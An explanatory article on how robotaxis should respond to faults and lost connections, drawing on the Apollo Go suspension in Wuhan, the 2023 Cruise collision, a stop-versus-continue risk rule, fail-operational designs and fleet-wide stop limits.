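Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April, and regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi licences. They gradually resumed after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June. Residents saw Apollo Go cars back on Wuhan's roads from early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, passengers could book rides in the Economic Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang districts.

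FintecDaily described the restart as a cautious trial in the outer parts of the city, away from the busiest roads. One user completed a trip in the Economic Development Zone, while others in Caidian could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car. Baidu updated its passenger notice on 18 August, and passengers now accept the risk of network faults and lost communications when they order a ride. The notice doesn't establish that either caused the March stoppage.

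China has also drafted a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems. Its drafters finished the version for official approval on 16 June. According to the July commentary, the standard requires a car's onboard system to carry out a reasonable control strategy when communications are unstable or remote help fails, and doesn't allow it to rely on remote staff instead.

This would rule out a car that cannot act until somebody answers. It may not rule out what happened in Wuhan, because an onboard computer could also stop the car in the fast lane. Much will depend on what inspectors accept as "reasonable" and whether they test it by cutting the connection on a busy road.

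### When pulling over is the wrong manoeuvre

The 2023 Cruise collision shows why robotaxis should not always pull over instead of stopping in the lane.

A car with a human driver hit the woman first and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which braked but ran over her. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the robotaxi's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car was programmed to clear the lane after a side impact, so it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

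One of the car's side cameras showed part of the woman's body, but the software did not track her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

In most minor collisions, moving to the roadside protects everyone involved. Here, the software started the manoeuvre on the basis of a wrong answer about what it had hit. The car needed evidence that it was safe to move, just as it needs evidence before it enters an intersection. A safer order of decisions might be:

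```
if the car has hit something
   and cannot confirm that nobody is under or beside it:
       stay still, call for help
else if the path to the roadside is confirmed clear:
       pull over
else:
       stop in the lane with hazard lights on
```

Under this rule, a robotaxi would block the lane after many harmless bumps while someone checked underneath it, but a few minutes of blocked traffic are much less serious than driving over a person. The rule works only if the car detects that it has hit something. "Cannot confirm" must also include cases where the software has lost track of someone who was just in front of the car, or the software would treat the path as clear.

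### Comparing the risk of stopping with the risk of continuing

A stationary car on an expressway is arguably not in a safe state. Drivers behind it may be travelling at 80 km/h and expect the fast lane to be clear. A fail-closed monitor treats movement as the dangerous action and blocks it, but stopping on this road is also dangerous and may shift the risk from the car's passengers to the driver behind.

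Designers can compare the two risks with a simple rule. The car should stop if:

chance of harm if it continues × severity > chance of harm if it stops × severity

The two products are equal at the break-even point. The rule applies to any pair of responses, so the designers can also use it to compare pulling over with stopping in the lane.

In Wuhan, at least three collisions occurred among about 100 stopped cars, which very roughly suggests that stopping on a busy road carries a collision risk of about 3%. If a collision caused by continuing would be just as severe, the car should stop only if the chance of causing one is above 3%. If continuing might lead to a collision ten times as severe, such as one with a pedestrian, the threshold falls to 0.3%.

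The next table applies the rule to a car on an expressway, one kilometre from an exit. It uses the 3% from Wuhan and gives a rear-end collision a severity of 1. The other figures are invented, including the severity of 2 for a collision caused by the moving car.

| What the car has lost | Risk if it stops in the lane | Risk if it drives slowly to the exit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud connection | 3% × 1 = 0.03 | 0.05% × 2 = 0.001 | Drive to the exit |
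| Front lidar, with radar and cameras working | 3% × 1 = 0.03 | 0.5% × 2 = 0.01 | Drive to the exit |
| All of its sensors | 3% × 1 = 0.03 | 50% × 2 = 1 | Stop |

On a quiet residential street, the risk of stopping might be 100 times lower, at 0.0003, so the car should stop in all three cases. The best response to a missing answer depends on the road as well as the fault, so the car has to identify what kind of road it is on.

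The 3% may be too low, because other collisions may never have appeared on social media. It may also be too high for a company that reaches its cars sooner. If the danger is the same for every minute a car is stopped in the lane, moving the car after 10 minutes instead of 60 cuts the risk by about five sixths.

The chance of harm if the car continues is often even harder to estimate, because the monitor has just lost the data that would show how dangerous the road ahead is. Assuming that the road is as safe as usual would be a mistake. Designers can make a cautious estimate in advance for each kind of fault and road, and store the resulting choice in the car. This wouldn't have helped Cruise's car, whose response was based on a wrong description of the collision.

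Suppressing the response to avoid false alarms, as Uber did with hard braking in its Tempe test car, does not solve the problem either. The car can usually start with something milder than a full stop.

### Graded responses and a fallback on board

In a *graded response*, the car limits its driving only as much as the missing information requires. If it loses its cloud connection, it can stop accepting new passengers and either finish the current trip or drive to a parking place. If it loses one lidar, it can slow down and leave the expressway. It has to stop at once only if it can no longer detect whether the road ahead is clear.

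This is still fail-closed, because each car loses the permissions that depend on what it has lost. The car without a cloud connection may no longer start a new trip, and the car without a front lidar may no longer drive at full speed. Both can keep their other permissions.

A *local fallback* does the same for unanswered questions. Suppose a car at a dark traffic light asks for confirmation and gets no reply within a minute. It could turn right when there is a gap, look for a legal parking space and wait there. That may lengthen the passenger's trip, but it gets the car off the main road without help. The turn needs its own check that the path is clear.

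In the queue example, suppose every car leaves the lane after one minute without an answer. The cars send at most 20 requests a minute, so no more than about 20 would be blocking a lane at any moment, even if 150 requests were outstanding. The others would need somewhere to park, and many might not find it during a city-wide power cut.

### Cars that keep driving after a fault

A graded response works only if enough of the car still functions. Fail-operational design tries to ensure this by giving the car a second way to drive. Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, describe a design with three ways of controlling the car, which they call channels:

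- The *nominal channel* uses the full set of sensors and software for ordinary driving.
- The *safety channel* uses simpler software, a few sensors of its own and a second data network. It can still steer the car to a better place.
- The *emergency channel* uses no sensors and merely stops the car.

The design chooses between these responses based on the condition of the equipment and the car's surroundings. If the main computer crashes on an expressway, the safety channel can look for an exit. If that channel fails too, the car stops in its lane. This last resort needs so little equipment that it should be available after almost any fault.

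Aircraft such as the Boeing 777 use three complete channels and take a vote among them. Fu and colleagues consider this too expensive for cars. Their safety and emergency channels are cheaper because they do less, although the paper has no data on how much a manufacturer would save.

The safety channel may have to drive for some time. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier design whose developers warned that finding a safe place to stop could take several minutes. At 60 km/h, a car covers three kilometres in three minutes, and another part may fail on the way. Fu and colleagues therefore designed their system to allow for further faults while the car is already in a reduced mode. They proved that a formal model of their switching rules meets five safety requirements. The proof covers only the rules in the model, so it doesn't establish that a real safety channel will find the roadside in heavy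 rain.

A backup that has to work for only a few minutes need not be very reliable, but it does need to be independent of the main system. Suppose the backup fails once in 1,000 hours of use. The chance that it fails during a three-minute drive is one in 20,000. If one main failure in 100 also disables the backup, perhaps because both use the same power supply, the chance of having no backup after a main failure rises to about 1%, or 200 times as high. Ariane 5 was an extreme case, since the same calculation shut down both of its navigation units.

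A cloud connection can be another shared weakness. If neither the main computer nor the backup can drive without it, the backup won't help when the connection drops. An engineer could test for this by disconnecting a car from the network on a closed track and checking whether it can still reach the roadside with each computer in turn.

### How much hardware a car needs if it only has to stop

Extra channels and sensors cost money, so a manufacturer might prefer a car that stops after a fault. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) examines this choice in a computer model of a Level 4 car with eight sensors. The model covers camera, lidar and radar failures, misaligned sensors and dirty sensors.

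After each kind of fault, the modelled car can either keep driving in a reduced mode, which requires at least 70% of normal perception performance, or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and stop, which requires at least 50%. Ferreira and Fallahi checked these requirements separately for the front, rear, left and right of the car, because a car that perceives well overall may still detect almost nothing in one direction.

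They then removed the sensors one at a time and counted the additional cases in which coverage was too poor in some direction. There were 292 when the car was supposed to keep driving after a sensing fault, and 73, or 75% fewer, when it was supposed to stop after any of the five kinds of fault.

The number fell because stopping has lower requirements, not because the car became better at detecting things. Even with all eight sensors, the modelled car failed six of the checks for continued driving. It did worst at judging the speed of objects ahead in fog after the radars had failed, where it fell about 13 percentage points short of the required level. The stopping policy lowers the perception requirement by 20 points, so the car passes this check.

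The result mainly shows that a car needs less equipment if its designers require it to do less after a fault. Ferreira and Fallahi chose the sensor scores, requirements and costs as illustrations, and they warn that the results don't apply to any commercial car. They also left out the cost of towing, recovery, interrupted trips and cars out of service. The model includes no other traffic, so a stop in the fast lane counts the same as one on the shoulder.

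These omissions could change the decision. The cheapest design in the study saved about 5.5% of the car's lifetime cost, but the car had to stop after four kinds of sensing fault instead of continuing. An operator might lose that saving to towing bills and missed fares. The stopped car would also delay the people behind it, which the operator's accounts would not show.

### Limiting how many cars stop together

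The break-even rule for one car can be wrong for a fleet whose cars all have the same fault, because the harm from each stop tends to grow as more cars stop. A single stopped robotaxi may delay traffic by a few minutes, while 100 can block the routes that police and recovery crews would use to reach them.

An operator could limit the number of cars that may stop in traffic at the same time, but a car whose cameras have failed has to stop even if the limit has been reached. The limit should therefore apply only to cars that have a safer alternative, such as continuing to a parking place. When the number of stopped cars approaches the limit, the operator can stop accepting bookings and send the remaining cars to park a few at a time, much as Waymo did when it returned its fleet to the depots in waves.

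A central computer cannot enforce such a limit on cars that have lost contact with it. Each car would need instructions in advance, perhaps with a different place to park, so that they don't all head for the same exit. These instructions have to be stored on board and kept up to date, because a disconnected car can't check with the central computer whether its parking place is free.

It may be easier to prevent the cars from sharing a fault. An operator can install new software on 20 cars and watch them for a day before updating the other 980. It can also divide the fleet between two mobile networks and two cloud systems, so that losing one affects only half the cars. The operator then has to pay for equipment that seems unnecessary on most days, and the two systems need to be independent. If both rely on the same login server, one expired password could still stop every car in the city.
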